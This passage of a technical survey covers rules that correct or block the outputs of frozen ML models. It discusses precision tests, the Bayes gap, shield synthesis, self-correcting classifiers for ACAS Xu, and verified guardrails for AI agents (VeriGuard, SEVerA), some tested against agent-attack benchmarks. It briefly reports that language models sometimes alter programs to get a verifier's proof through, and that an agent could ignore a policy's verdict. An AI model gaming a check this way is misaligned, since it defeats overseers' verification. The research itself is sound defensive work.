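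Another of these experiments removed walking and driving from the training data. Rules learned from the same data could not assign either label, because no example had it. Also giving the program 20% of the available labelled walking and driving tracks was enough to raise accuracy by 17% to 18%. A correction rule can thus supply an answer that the base model cannot, but only if someone provides examples of it.

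In *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach*, Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) used models with two labels, "spike" and "no spike", to predict whether a metal's price would jump or drop sharply the next day. Their rules changed "no spike" to "spike" when certain other models predicted a spike. For the best cobalt model, recall rose from 0.65 to 0.85 and precision fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The test period had roughly 60 spikes, so the rules repaired about 12 errors and introduced about 4.

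The rules did not improve the most precise model for cobalt, copper or magnesium. Of the spikes the cobalt model predicted, 94% were real, but it found only 19% of all spikes, and the rules changed neither figure. The relabelling theorem may explain this, because a replacement label would have to be right more than 94% of the time to keep precision from falling.

A rule's condition may catch only a few of the model's errors. Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, used models that give each picture a coarse label, such as "tank", and a fine one, such as "T-72". When the two labels contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But on 2,100 test pictures from the ImageNet collection, the fine label was wrong about 300 times and the labels contradicted each other only 25 times, so most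 of the wrong fine labels were consistent with the coarse ones.

Kricheli and colleagues added conditions based on other models and selected them by their F1 for detecting errors instead of by the precision of the remaining labels. Their method reached an error F1 of 0.78 on the ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.73 for the learning program from the GPS experiments. That program scored only 0.46 on a third dataset, so its near-perfect scores on GPS tracks don't carry over to other tasks.

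They also report better classification, including a rise in fine-label accuracy from 54% to 62% on pictures of military vehicles. But these gains came from retraining the model with the learned rules as constraints, so they are not evidence that a correction rule could do the same for a model whose weights stay unchanged.

### Whether the trigger still works when conditions change

Shakarian and colleagues call a condition error detecting if the model's precision is no higher than usual when the condition holds. They call it distribution invariant, for a given set of data distributions, if it is error detecting under every one of them. Because the first definition includes conditions that make no difference to precision, a reviewer should check that precision is clearly lower when the condition holds.

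They give contradictions between labels as an example of an invariant condition. A contradiction proves that at least one label is wrong, whatever the data, but it doesn't show which. If a model becomes bad at recognising countries, most cars labelled both "Toyota" and "US" may be Toyotas, and withdrawing "Toyota" from them would then lower that label's precision.

The threshold in the test also rises when new data make the model less accurate, because the error rate among predictions that meet a trigger must exceed the model's overall error rate. If 60% of the predictions that meet a trigger are wrong, and that share stays the same, the trigger stops helping once the model's overall error rate reaches 60%.

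Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (*Multiple Distribution Shift*, 2025) tested whether learned rules could correct models' errors on simulated aerial pictures of a city. They trained six models to find objects, one on pictures of clear weather and the other five each on pictures of one kind of bad weather, and learned rules from the same pictures. They then applied the models and rules to three sets of pictures with mixed weather. On the hardest set, the clear-weather model's precision was 16%, down from 75% in clear weather. The rules raised it to 54%, while recall fell only from 14% to 13%. These rounded figures imply that the rules withdrew roughly 8,000 of 11,000 detections, and that at most about 250 of the withdrawn detections were right.

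The rules greatly improved the model's precision, but it still missed 87% of the objects. A missed object produces no detection, so a rule triggered by a predicted label cannot correct the error. The improvement also depended heavily on the model. Precision rose by two or three points on each set for the models trained in snow and dust, but the rules changed none of the reported figures for those trained in fog, rain and falling leaves.

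Hand-designed conditions are another weakness, because someone has to guess the likely causes of error in advance. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, instead learn the condition from the model's internal features. They summarise the training detections of each class by three typical points. A second model uses a new detection's distances to these points to estimate how likely the detection is to be an error, and the condition holds when the estimate passes a threshold.

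On 15 mixed-weather test sets, the method came within 0.002 of the F1 that hand-designed conditions achieved. But Leiva and colleagues first removed every detection that matched no real object, which nobody could do in deployment, so the result applies only to errors where the model gave a real object the wrong label. The method also needs features that many commercial models don't return.

### The part of an error that a correction can remove

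A different theorem limits every correction, whatever language its rules use. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers models that lose part of their input after deployment. For example, a heart-diagnosis model built for twelve-lead recordings may have to run on only a few leads.

For an input x, let m(x) be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Let π(x) be the best possible prediction, the true probabilities of those answers given everything the correction can read. The difference m(x) − π(x) is the Bayes gap. The theorem covers two standard measures of error for probabilities, cross-entropy and squared error. For squared error, it amounts to

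expected error = ‖m(x) − π(x)‖² + ambiguity,

where the first term adds up the squared gaps over all answers. The ambiguity depends only on π(x), so changing the prediction can't reduce it. The reason is simple: two cases that look identical to the correction get the same treatment, even if their right answers differ. A correction can therefore remove the gap and nothing more.

Suppose some scanned documents have lost the sender's address, and 03/04/2026 means 4 March in 60% of them and 3 April in the rest. A model that gives exactly these probabilities and returns 4 March is wrong on 40% of the documents, and no rule that uses only the scan can do better. The gap is zero and the ambiguity is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48.

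A model that is certain the date is 4 March has an expected error of 0.80. A correction can reduce this by 0.32 by lowering the model's confidence to the right level. The corrected confidence would help a rule decide which documents to send to a person, but accuracy would not change because 4 March would still be the more likely date.

Now suppose that the addresses are legible, that 99% of American senders put the month first, and that the model swaps the day and month in a quarter of their dates. This model makes fewer errors than the one without addresses, yet a rule that reads American senders' dates month first could fix nearly all of them. When a model does badly because information is missing, most of its errors may come from ambiguity, and a rule can then correct few of them.

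Pham Cong and colleagues tested this with artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities. They built 12 versions of a model, all about 65% accurate, whose errors came in different proportions from bias and from ambiguity. Their correction method, GUARD, mixes the model's prediction with the average label of similar cases and limits how often corrections do harm. The most biased version gained 11 percentage points of accuracy, and the version with almost no bias gained nothing. Across the 12 versions, the gain in accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. The evidence from real models is weaker because nobody knows the true probabilities.

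A retrained model has the same limit on accuracy if it reads the same input. Additional information, such as a register of suppliers' addresses, would raise the limit by resolving many of the ambiguous dates. A second model that reads the same scan doesn't raise the limit, but it can still help if its predictions are closer to the best possible ones than the first model's.

### Checks before anyone synthesises a rule

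A reviewer can run the precision test by comparing the error rate among outputs that meet the rule's condition with the error rate among all outputs, using data the base model was not trained on. Models usually make fewer errors on their training data, so including it would make the overall error rate look too low and the test too easy to pass. The date rule from the first section passes comfortably, since 90 of the 120 dates that met its condition were wrong (75%), compared with 300 of all 2,000 dates (15%).

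Reviewers who have only a collection of errors can still do a version of this test. A condition raises precision exactly when it holds for a larger share of a label's wrong predictions than of all its predictions, and reviewers can measure the second share without knowing which predictions are correct. In the worked example, the shares are 40% and 10%. However, the collected errors must be typical of the model's errors, and users may report only the conspicuous ones.

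If a rule replaces the model's answer, the reviewer should list the right answers for the cases that trigger it. The replacement has to be right more often than the model's own answer. Swapping day and month gives the right date in 90 of the 120 cases, compared with 30 before. The reviewer should also check separately how the replacement affects the precision of the new label. If no replacement passes, blocking the output or sending it to a person may still be worthwhile.

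To check whether a trigger still works when conditions change, the reviewer can repeat the counts for each supplier, season or site. A pooled figure can hide a group in which the model is wrong no more often than usual when the trigger fires.

The Bayes gap is harder to measure, but a developer can get a good indication of it by showing a few people exactly what the rule can read and asking them for the right answer. If they can't recover it, the rule probably needs another source of information. With enough labelled cases, a developer can also fit a mixture like the one Pham Cong and colleagues used and look at the weight on the correction. In a separate run with three versions of their artificial model, that weight fell from 0.75 to 0.03 as the gap disappeared. A weight near zero suggests that the gap is small, but it can also result from estimating the correction from too few labels.

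## Proving that a rule meets a written specification

A test covers only the outputs that someone has tried. A proof can cover every output the base model could ever produce, provided someone has written down what makes an output acceptable. Let S(x, y) mean that output y meets the specification for input x. For a rule with trigger t and action a, the proof has two parts, and both must hold for every x and every y:

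- If t(x, y) holds, the result a(x, y) meets the specification.
- If t(x, y) does not hold, the unchanged output y already meets it.

Because y stands for any output, the proof does not depend on the base model and still holds if the vendor retrains or replaces that model.

Suppose the specification for the date rule is that every delivered date exists. A program can test the rule on all 365 dates of 2026. Swapping day and month gives a real date only if the day is 12 or less, so the swap works for 144 dates and fails for the other 221. For example, 25 March would become the third day of the 25th month. Adding "the day is 12 or less" to the trigger removes these counterexamples. The second part of the proof still fails because the model might return 31 February, which the rule would leave alone. To meet the specification, the developer also needs a filter after the rule that blocks impossible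 dates.

### A shield for a traffic light

Hardware engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. A circuit can be too complex to verify, or its supplier may keep the design secret. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small second circuit, called a shield, to the first one's output. At every time step, the shield reads the first circuit's input and output, and immediately changes the output if it would violate one of a few critical properties.

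Their example is a controller for the lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The real controller may weigh traffic, time of day and weather, but the shield enforces only three properties:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

The first two properties concern a single moment, so a table with eight cases defines a shield for them.

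| Controller's output | No emergency vehicle | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Highway green | Unchanged | Both red |
| Farm road green | Unchanged | Both red |
| Both green | Highway green only | Both red |

Anyone can check the table against the two demands that Bloem and colleagues make of a shield. Correctness means the delivered output always satisfies the properties. Minimum interference means the shield changes an output only when it must, and then as little as possible. Without the second demand, a shield could keep both lights red forever, which would satisfy all three properties but never let anyone cross.

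The rule about passing through red is harder to enforce because it depends on earlier steps. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller now turns both lights green. The shield can legally turn both red or leave only the farm road green. It can't determine which of these the controller should have produced, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Turning both red is better here because either road can have green next. If the shield left the farm road green and the controller then gave green to the highway, the shield would have to correct the output again.

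A synthesis program builds the shield by solving a game. One player picks the sensor reading and the controller's output, and the other picks the shield's output. The program looks for a strategy for the second player that always satisfies the properties, whatever the first player does. That strategy becomes the shield, so synthesizing the shield also proves that it satisfies the properties. The shield depends only on the written properties, unlike shields that developers derive from a neural policy.

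Bloem and colleagues define minimum interference by letting the shield deviate from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row after a violation. If the controller commits another violation during those steps, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits how much it changes the output. A controller that often makes mistakes can therefore lose much of its normal behaviour, even though every delivered output is safe.

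### Reordering a classifier's scores

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a final layer that rearranges the scores when their order breaks a constraint. Each constraint has the form

if P(x) holds, then Q(y) must hold.

P is a condition on the input that a program can decide. Q combines comparisons such as y₁ < y₀ with "and" and "or", where y₀ and y₁ are the scores of classes 0 and 1. Constraints can therefore restrict the order of the scores but not their size.

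The main application is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no change needed), or a weak or strong turn to either side. One constraint says that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In symbols, Q is

y₁ < y₀ or y₂ < y₀ or y₃ < y₀ or y₄ < y₀.

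The added layer returns the scores unchanged if they satisfy all the constraints. Otherwise it works in these steps:

1. It finds the constraints whose condition P holds for this input and combines their requirements.
2. It rewrites the result as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons that must all hold.
3. For each alternative, it draws an arrow from the class that must score higher to the class that must score lower. Some order of the classes satisfies the alternative exactly when the arrows form no loop.
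4. It takes the first alternative without a loop, starting with those that allow the model's own prediction to stay on top.
5. It ranks the classes in an order that respects the arrows, with the model's prediction first if possible, and hands out the original scores in that order.

If every alternative contains a loop, no output can satisfy the constraints, and the layer abstains. It can't abstain in any other case, which rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

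In an example from Leino and colleagues, the network ranks a weak left turn first but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The correction layer selects the alternative y₂ < y₀, which puts the score for "clear of conflict" above the score for a weak right turn.

| Advice | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict (y₀) | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left (y₁) | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right (y₂) | 300 | 140 |
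| Strong left (y₃) | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right (y₄) | 500 | 500 |

The prediction is still a weak left turn. Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected output always keeps the model's top prediction if any permitted output has that prediction on top. They call this property transparency.

Transparency leads to a theorem about accuracy. Write F(x) for the model's prediction, F′(x) for the prediction after correction and F*(x) for the right answer. The premise is that accuracy is consistent with the constraints:

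for every x, some permitted output has F*(x) on top.

The conclusion is that

if F(x) = F*(x), then F′(x) = F*(x).

The proof starts from the case where the model is right, so its prediction is F*(x). By the premise, some permitted output ranks that class highest, so by transparency the correction keeps the prediction. The rule therefore does no harm on any input, however the inputs are distributed. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule will repair any errors, since the correction may replace a forbidden wrong answer with a permitted wrong one.

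It also covers only the top class. In the table, swapping the scores 100 and 140 would have been enough, but the layer changed three scores. This matters for ACAS Xu. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages each advice's score over the states the aircraft might be in and follows the highest average. A change lower in the ranking can therefore alter the advice the aircraft receives, even though every individual prediction stays the same.

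### When the right answer breaks a constraint

Another ACAS Xu constraint, φ₈, permits only "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn as the top advice in certain situations. Suppose that in one of these situations the network recommends a strong left turn and the test data label that advice as correct. The premise fails because the constraint forbids a strong left turn as the top advice. The layer has to change the prediction, and the evaluation counts the change as a harm.

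Whether the aircraft is worse off depends on whether the label or the constraint is wrong. In their evaluation, Leino and colleagues took the labels from the original networks because the real training data were not public. A strong left turn would be marked correct because the original network had chosen it, even if the constraint was right to exclude it. The original networks therefore scored 100%, and no correction could count as fixing an error.

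The corrected networks also scored 100%. The tests used 5,000 random points for each of the 45 networks, and the layer did not have to change the top advice at any of them. Earlier verification work had shown that violations of φ₈ exist, but a reviewer with only the random tests would have seen no reason to enforce it. The proof covers the rare inputs that the tests missed, but the evaluation does not measure accuracy on those inputs.

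When the correct classes are known only through examples, nobody can prove that the constraints always permit them, but a reviewer can look for counterexamples without running the model. A program checks whether the constraints allow each example's label to be the top class. A forbidden label points to an error in the data or the specification, and a person should determine which before release.

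The premise is weakest when there are only two classes, because a constraint on their order then determines the answer. Leino and colleagues also tested a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, using 500 constraints that each require the same answer throughout a small region around a given input. The original network provably met 328 of them, and the corrected one met all 500. But if the required answer is wrong for part of a region, the layer will enforce the error there.

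### Proofs about rules that language models write

The specifications so far came from engineers. VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) built for AI agents, starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "the agent may not email anyone outside the company." A language model writes a policy function in Python that allows or denies an action. It also writes the formal constraints that the function must satisfy. If the request is ambiguous, the system prompts the user for clarification, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available.

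VeriGuard then runs automatically generated unit tests on the function, covering typical and unusual cases. Next, Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that if the function's arguments meet the stated preconditions, its result meets the stated postconditions. VeriGuard returns any failed test or proof to the language model, which revises the code. This loop stops after a fixed number of attempts, even if the proof still fails, so a reviewer should confirm that the proof succeeded for the released version.

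The function needs arguments, such as a list of recipients, which a language model extracts from the agent's text at run time. The proof doesn't cover this extraction. One example in VeriGuard's prompt contains a message to be sent to alex@example.com and to "Dona Jhonson". The text gives no address for Dona, but the extracted list includes dona@example.com. A policy that checks for company addresses would approve this list, and its proof would be valid, even though the second address may be wrong.

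Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, the average attack success rate fell from 51.9% to zero, and the share of tasks the agents completed rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. These results don't show that the proofs helped, because a simpler guardrail, in which a language model judged each action directly, also cut attack success to zero. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof step.

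The simpler guardrail let agents complete only 40.2% of their tasks, but the way VeriGuard intervenes may explain much of that gap. Agents using VeriGuard completed 38.1% of their tasks when it blocked a whole forbidden action. They completed 63.3% when it stopped only the suspicious tool call and told the agent which policy it had broken, so that the agent could plan again. When VeriGuard reported violations to the agent without stopping anything, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. The agent could then ignore the policy's verdict, so a proof about that verdict was not enough to prevent attacks.

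Another benchmark tests whether agents refuse web actions that safety rules forbid for particular users. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard caught 99.0% of forbidden actions, but 8.7% of the actions it blocked were permitted. If a policy passed verification, such errors must come from something the proof doesn't cover, such as constraints that misstate the safety rules or arguments that were extracted incorrectly.

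### A guaranteed fallback

When a filter blocks an output, the system is left without one. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing each call to a generative model with a contract and a fallback program. The contract is a condition that a program can evaluate on any concrete output. SEVerA draws an output from the model and checks it. If the output fails, SEVerA gives the model a list of the conditions the output broke and draws another. After a fixed number of failures, SEVerA runs the fallback, which a verifier has already proved to meet the contract.

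Every result that leaves this loop either passed the check or came from the fallback, so it is guaranteed to meet the contract. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights, so SEVerA fine-tunes the model after the proof is complete.

One of its tasks is to add annotations to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, so that the verifier can prove them correct. Models sometimes alter the program itself to get the proof through, so the contract requires the output to be a valid program that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which meets the contract but doesn't help the user. A system could meet the contract every time by always using the fallback, so a reviewer should ask how often it runs.

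On this task, 97.0% of SEVerA's programs were verified, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. SEVerA had no contract violations on any task, but the proof guarantees this and would do so even for a much worse system. On an airline customer service benchmark, where the contract encodes the airline's policies, the agent passed 52.6% of tasks and failed the rest without breaking any policy.

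The proof also rests on facts about library functions that the user supplies and SEVerA doesn't verify. For example, Banerjee and colleagues assume that for every real x up to 1, raising x to a larger exponent never gives a larger result. This axiom is true for x between 0 and 1 but false for negative numbers, since (−2)² is 4 and (−2)¹ is −2. Their example program uses it only for positive x, so it causes no error there. But the verifier would accept it for negative x too, so a reviewer has to read such assumptions as carefully as the specification.

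### Limits on what a repair may change

A rule can also meet its specification while damaging a part of the output that the specification doesn't mention. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) deals with this problem in database queries that language models write. In the paper's example, a user wants the district of the account linked to order 33333. The model's query refers to the account table without including it. Asked to repair the query, a language model adds the missing table but drops the condition that selects order 33333. The new query runs without an error and returns a district for every account that has an order.

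Post-SQLFix rejects this repair because each type of repair has an edit boundary, a list of the parts of the query that it may change. A repair that adds a missing table may change only the tables and the links between them, so the selected columns and the filter conditions must stay as they were. Post-SQLFix analyses each proposed query without running it and accepts it only if

- it has fewer rule violations than before,
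- no violation that an earlier repair removed has come back, and
- the edit boundaries account for every change.

These are run-time checks on each repair. Guo and colleagues prove in advance only that any sequence of accepted repairs has these properties and that the process always stops.

Post-SQLFix was tested on 1,534 questions, using a query generator built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the generated queries, 306 failed to run. Repairs guided by the database's error messages reduced that number to 72, and Post-SQLFix reduced it to 16. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 51.3% with the repairs guided by error messages and to 52.9% with Post-SQLFix. Post-SQLFix fixed 290 failing queries but produced a net gain of only about 107 right answers, so many of the repaired queries probably still gave wrong results. Accuracy was 52.0% without the acceptance checks, so the checks added 0.9 points,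 although they stopped up to 77 improper edits in 308 repaired queries.

### Checking a whole rule set without data

Developers usually release several rules together, and individually correct rules can still interfere with one another. Reviewers can look for four kinds of interference using only the rules' text.

Rules conflict if they can apply to the same case and no output satisfies them all. Such conflicts can be easy to miss. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one constraint requires class 1 to score higher when x is at most 0.5, and another requires class 0 to score higher when x is at least 0.5, so they conflict only when x is exactly 0.5. The self-correcting layer would abstain there at run time, but a reviewer can find the conflict earlier by searching for inputs that meet both conditions and checking whether the combined orderings form a loop. Deciding whether ordering constraints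 have a solution is NP-complete in general, though the sets in their experiments were not difficult to solve.

The result can also depend on the order of the rules. Suppose a second rule blocks any delivery date more than 90 days away. An American supplier writes 03/12/2026 in a letter that arrives on 1 March, and the model returns 3 December. Swapping the day and month first gives 12 March, which passes, but running the blocking rule first withholds the date. The order of two rules doesn't matter if they never apply to the same output and neither can create an output that triggers the other. For any other pair, the developer can use a solver or an exhaustive search to look for an output on which the two orders give different results, and then choose which rule runs first.

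Termination matters when a system reapplies its rules until none of them fires. The standard way to prove it is to find a whole number that falls with every step and can't go below zero. Post-SQLFix uses the number of violations. A query that starts with three violations can go through at most three accepted repairs, and since the model gets five attempts at each, it makes at most 15 proposals. The date rule has no such number because it fires on its own output, so a system that reapplied it until it stopped firing would run forever.

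A related check is whether applying a rule twice gives the same result as applying it once:

r(x, r(x, y)) = r(x, y), where r(x, y) is what the rule delivers for input x and output y.

Mathematicians call such a rule idempotent. The self-correcting layer is idempotent because its first result satisfies the constraints, and it leaves any output that satisfies them unchanged. The date rule isn't, because it turns 3 April into 4 March, and a second application restores the error since the sender is still American. Of the 144 dates that can be swapped, only the 12 with equal day and month are still correct after a second application. Accidental repetition is common enough to worry about. For example, someone may rerun a job that crashed halfway, or two services may load the same rule.

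The remedy is to make the action depend on the document instead of the previous output. A rule that rereads an American sender's date with the month first gives 4 March however many times it runs. It also leaves unchanged the dates the model had already read correctly, including the "March 4" from Ohio that the swap would make wrong.

### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

Critics of formal verification object that a proof is only as good as its specification, and the systems above support this objection. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on a person checking the constraints that the language model wrote. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude what the user meant from their definition of soundness. Specifications can also be too strict. Post-SQLFix requires the tables in a query to be connected by foreign keys, the links that a database's designer has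 declared. The analyser would therefore report a violation for a correct query that matches two tables on something else, such as a city name.

A partial specification still rules out the failures it lists. The traffic shield can't make the controller efficient, but it does keep the two roads from ever having a green light at the same time. People can often state what must never happen even when they can't define the right output. Leino and colleagues observe that experts' safety specifications often take this form and leave the choice among permitted answers to training. A reviewer can also read a short list of prohibitions in full and dispute it.

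Prohibitions alone would favour a rule that blocks everything, so they need to be paired with a guarantee such as transparency, or with a count of harms on held-out outputs that has a statistical bound. Prohibitions can still improve a rule. Suppose the developer forbids the original date rule from swapping the day and month when the new date would be earlier than the letter. An American letter of 20 March gives the delivery date as 04/03/2026, and the model correctly returns 3 April. Swapping would give 4 March, before the letter was written, so the rule leaves the correct date unchanged. If the letter were dated 1 March, both delivery dates would be possible, and the rule would still change the correct date to the wrong one.

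## How rules fail when examples are few

When a specification doesn't cover a case, a learned rule's behaviour comes from its examples, and a few examples usually fit many different rules.

### What three corrections leave open

Suppose reviewers have corrected three dates, all from American senders.

| Date in the document | Model's output | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2026 | 3 April | 4 March |
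| 05/06/2026 | 5 June | 6 May |
| 02/09/2026 | 2 September | 9 February |

At least three rules make all these corrections:

- Swap day and month always.
- Swap for American senders.
- Swap when both numbers are at most 12.

All three rules are consistent with the corrections, so the corrections give no reason to prefer one. To choose, a reviewer needs a distinguishing input, such as a letter in which a German supplier writes 03/04/2026 and the model correctly returns 3 April. "Swap for American senders" leaves this date alone, while the other two rules change it to 4 March. No single date can separate all three rules, because each rule either swaps it or doesn't, so at least two must agree. The next table adds two more documents, and the model has read every date in it correctly.

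| Sender and date | Swap always | Swap for American senders | Swap when both numbers are at most 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, 03/04/2026 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| German, 25/03/2026 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| American, 03/25/2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule fails at least once, so none is the intended one. A rule that requires both an American sender and two numbers no greater than 12 gets all three documents right, but it would still spoil the "March 4" from Ohio.

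The number of rules that fit the examples grows quickly as the rule language gains conditions. Suppose ten of its conditions hold for all three corrected documents, such as "the date contains slashes", "the document is a scan" and "the year is 2026". A trigger can require any combination of these conditions, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 triggers fit the examples.

More examples help only if they distinguish between the possible rules. *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who wants one part of a date and gives three examples: 07 from 07-07-1999, 02 from 02-02-1955 and 10 from 10-10-2002. The first two numbers of each date are equal, so more examples like these wouldn't show which one the user wants. Given 09-07-1995, the synthesis program picked the wrong one.

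Kumar and colleagues describe five signs of ambiguity in examples that extract text. A reviewer can look for them without running any synthesis. The extracted text

- always has the same length,
- always starts or ends at the same position,
- is identical in every example,
- always consists of the same type of character, or
- occurs more than once in the input.

One better example can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a user gives three examples, extracting 12 from ABCD_12, 535 from BDJ_535 and 443 from GE_443. The user may want the number after the underscore or everything after it. If the last example is instead GE_D443 with the output D443, only the second reading fits.

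### Program patches that only passed their tests

Software engineers have seen this failure on a large scale in automatic program repair, where a tool edits a faulty program until it passes its tests. Each test is an example of what the program should do. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests, and overfitting if it is plausible but doesn't do what the developer intended.

In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined the patches of three repair tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports that 92% to 98% of these patches were overfitting, depending on the tool. Most of the plausible patches only deleted functionality. Deleting the code behind a failure removes the failure, and a weak set of tests may not check what else that code did. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated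 and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019), Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the three tools.

*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) notes that the deletions often caused security flaws or removed functions that users needed. When Qi and colleagues wrote extra tests that exposed the bad patches and gave them to GenProg, it found no patches at all, so the original tests had made the tool look more capable than it was.

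Later tools did better, but overfitting remained common. Le and colleagues measured overfitting rates of 73% to 81% in 2018 on two collections of C programs. Ye and colleagues gathered 638 patches that 14 tools had produced for Java programs. People had judged 381 of these patches to be overfitting. Ye and colleagues generated random tests from the developers' fixes and ran them on the patches. The tests caught 274 of the 381, or 72%, as well as 10 overfitting patches that earlier researchers had read and classified as correct. Correction rules are usually harder to check, because no one has a finished program that gives the right answer for every random input.

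Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) write in *ComPass* that overfitting is still a key concern in program repair. To address it, they trained a model to judge whether a patch is correct. The model classified about 88% of 2,274 patches correctly.

### How many examples are enough

Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SynGuar*, calculate how many examples a synthesis program needs before its result is probably close to the target. They start from a bound that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987:

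m > (1/ε) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

- m is the number of new examples, drawn independently from the inputs on which the rule will run.
- ε is the highest acceptable error rate, where an error is any input on which the rule and the target give different results.
- |H| is the number of rules that the synthesis program could still return before it sees the new examples.
- δ is the acceptable probability that it returns a rule with a higher error rate anyway.

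The proof starts with a rule whose error rate is above ε. This rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring that product to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

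Halving the acceptable error rate doubles the number of examples needed, because 1/ε multiplies everything else. The number of candidate rules and δ matter less because they enter through logarithms. At an error rate of 5%, multiplying the number of candidate rules by ten adds only 46 examples, and halving δ adds 14.

Wang, Baluta and colleagues show how the bound works on a task that takes the first four words of a text and puts commas between them. For example, "R 3 6VCs Q" becomes "R,3,6VCs,Q". Their tool, SynGuar, computes an upper limit on the number of programs that fit the examples so far.

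| Examples seen | Consistent programs, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 8 | 144 |
| 11 | 36 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the synthesizer returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because the first separator happened to come after two characters in both examples. It was still overfitting after nine examples. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples didn't reduce the number of remaining programs, which suggests that those programs already agreed on them.

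With 18 programs left, a 5% error rate and 98% confidence (δ = 0.02), the bound gives

m > 20 × (ln 18 + ln 50) = 20 × (2.89 + 3.91) ≈ 136.

SynGuar therefore requires 137 more examples, for a total of 149. If it had applied the bound after the first example, it would have required 2,018. The 137 must be new because the first 12 determined which 18 programs remained. Even if only one program had remained, the bound would have required 79, the same number as for any rule fixed before testing.

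SynGuar made a large difference in experiments. One synthesis program produced the correct result in all 32 runs on 14 of 16 text tasks with SynGuar, and on none of them when it was given four random examples per run instead. Counting by task exaggerates the contrast, since one bad run is enough to fail a task. With SynGuar, 481 of 512 runs were correct, compared with 176 without it. A second synthesis program solved 53 of 59 tasks in every run with SynGuar, compared with 36 when it had only the examples supplied with the benchmark.

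The two programs needed 197 and 357 examples on average. These took almost no effort to produce, because the inputs were random strings and the researchers had a target program that could label them. For the date rule, a person would have to read every document to label it.

### What the bound leaves out for correction rules

The error rate in the bound covers all inputs, but a correction rule leaves most outputs unchanged. The date rule fires on 6% of outputs, so it could be wrong in five of every six firings and still meet a 5% limit. If the base model is right 97% of the time, even a rule that never fires meets the limit. To guarantee that at most 5% of the date rule's firings are wrong, a reviewer would need ε = 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. With 18 candidates, this requires 2,268 new examples instead of 137.

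The bound also assumes that the returned rule agrees with every example. A random sample of delivery dates would soon include one where the model extracted an order date instead. No rule that only swaps day and month can fix that, so a synthesis program that requires a perfect fit would return nothing. A single mislabelled example can have the same effect, or eliminate the intended rule and leave a worse one.

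The number of examples needed to check a learned rule depends on how many candidate rules it was chosen from, and these are hard to count when a language model writes them as free-form code. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) uses the length of the code instead, since there are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits. For code of up to 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters), being 98% confident that the error rate is at most 5% would take about 139,000 examples. He recommends fixing the program first and checking it on examples drawn afterwards, which removes the number of candidates from the calculation.

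### When the examples are collected failures

Independence is the assumption that fails most often in practice. People usually synthesise a correction rule from errors that someone noticed, which are not a random sample of the model's outputs.

Suppose the reviewers collect 149 misread American dates, as many examples as the text-splitting task needed. The rule "swap always" fits all 149, but it would spoil nearly every date that the model reads correctly, and those were 85% of all dates in the sample of 2,000 from the first section. Anyone who applied the bound here would wrongly conclude that the rule probably fails on at most 5% of documents. Collecting more misread American dates can't eliminate the rule, because swapping is correct for every one of them. The examples must therefore include outputs that were already right, in roughly the proportion in which they occur.

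Examples can also depend on one another. If one supplier sends 20 letters from the same template, they are likely to contain the same kind of date in the same place, so they may provide little more evidence than one letter would. Likewise, 149 examples are much weaker evidence if they come from six suppliers.

### Preferring simple rules

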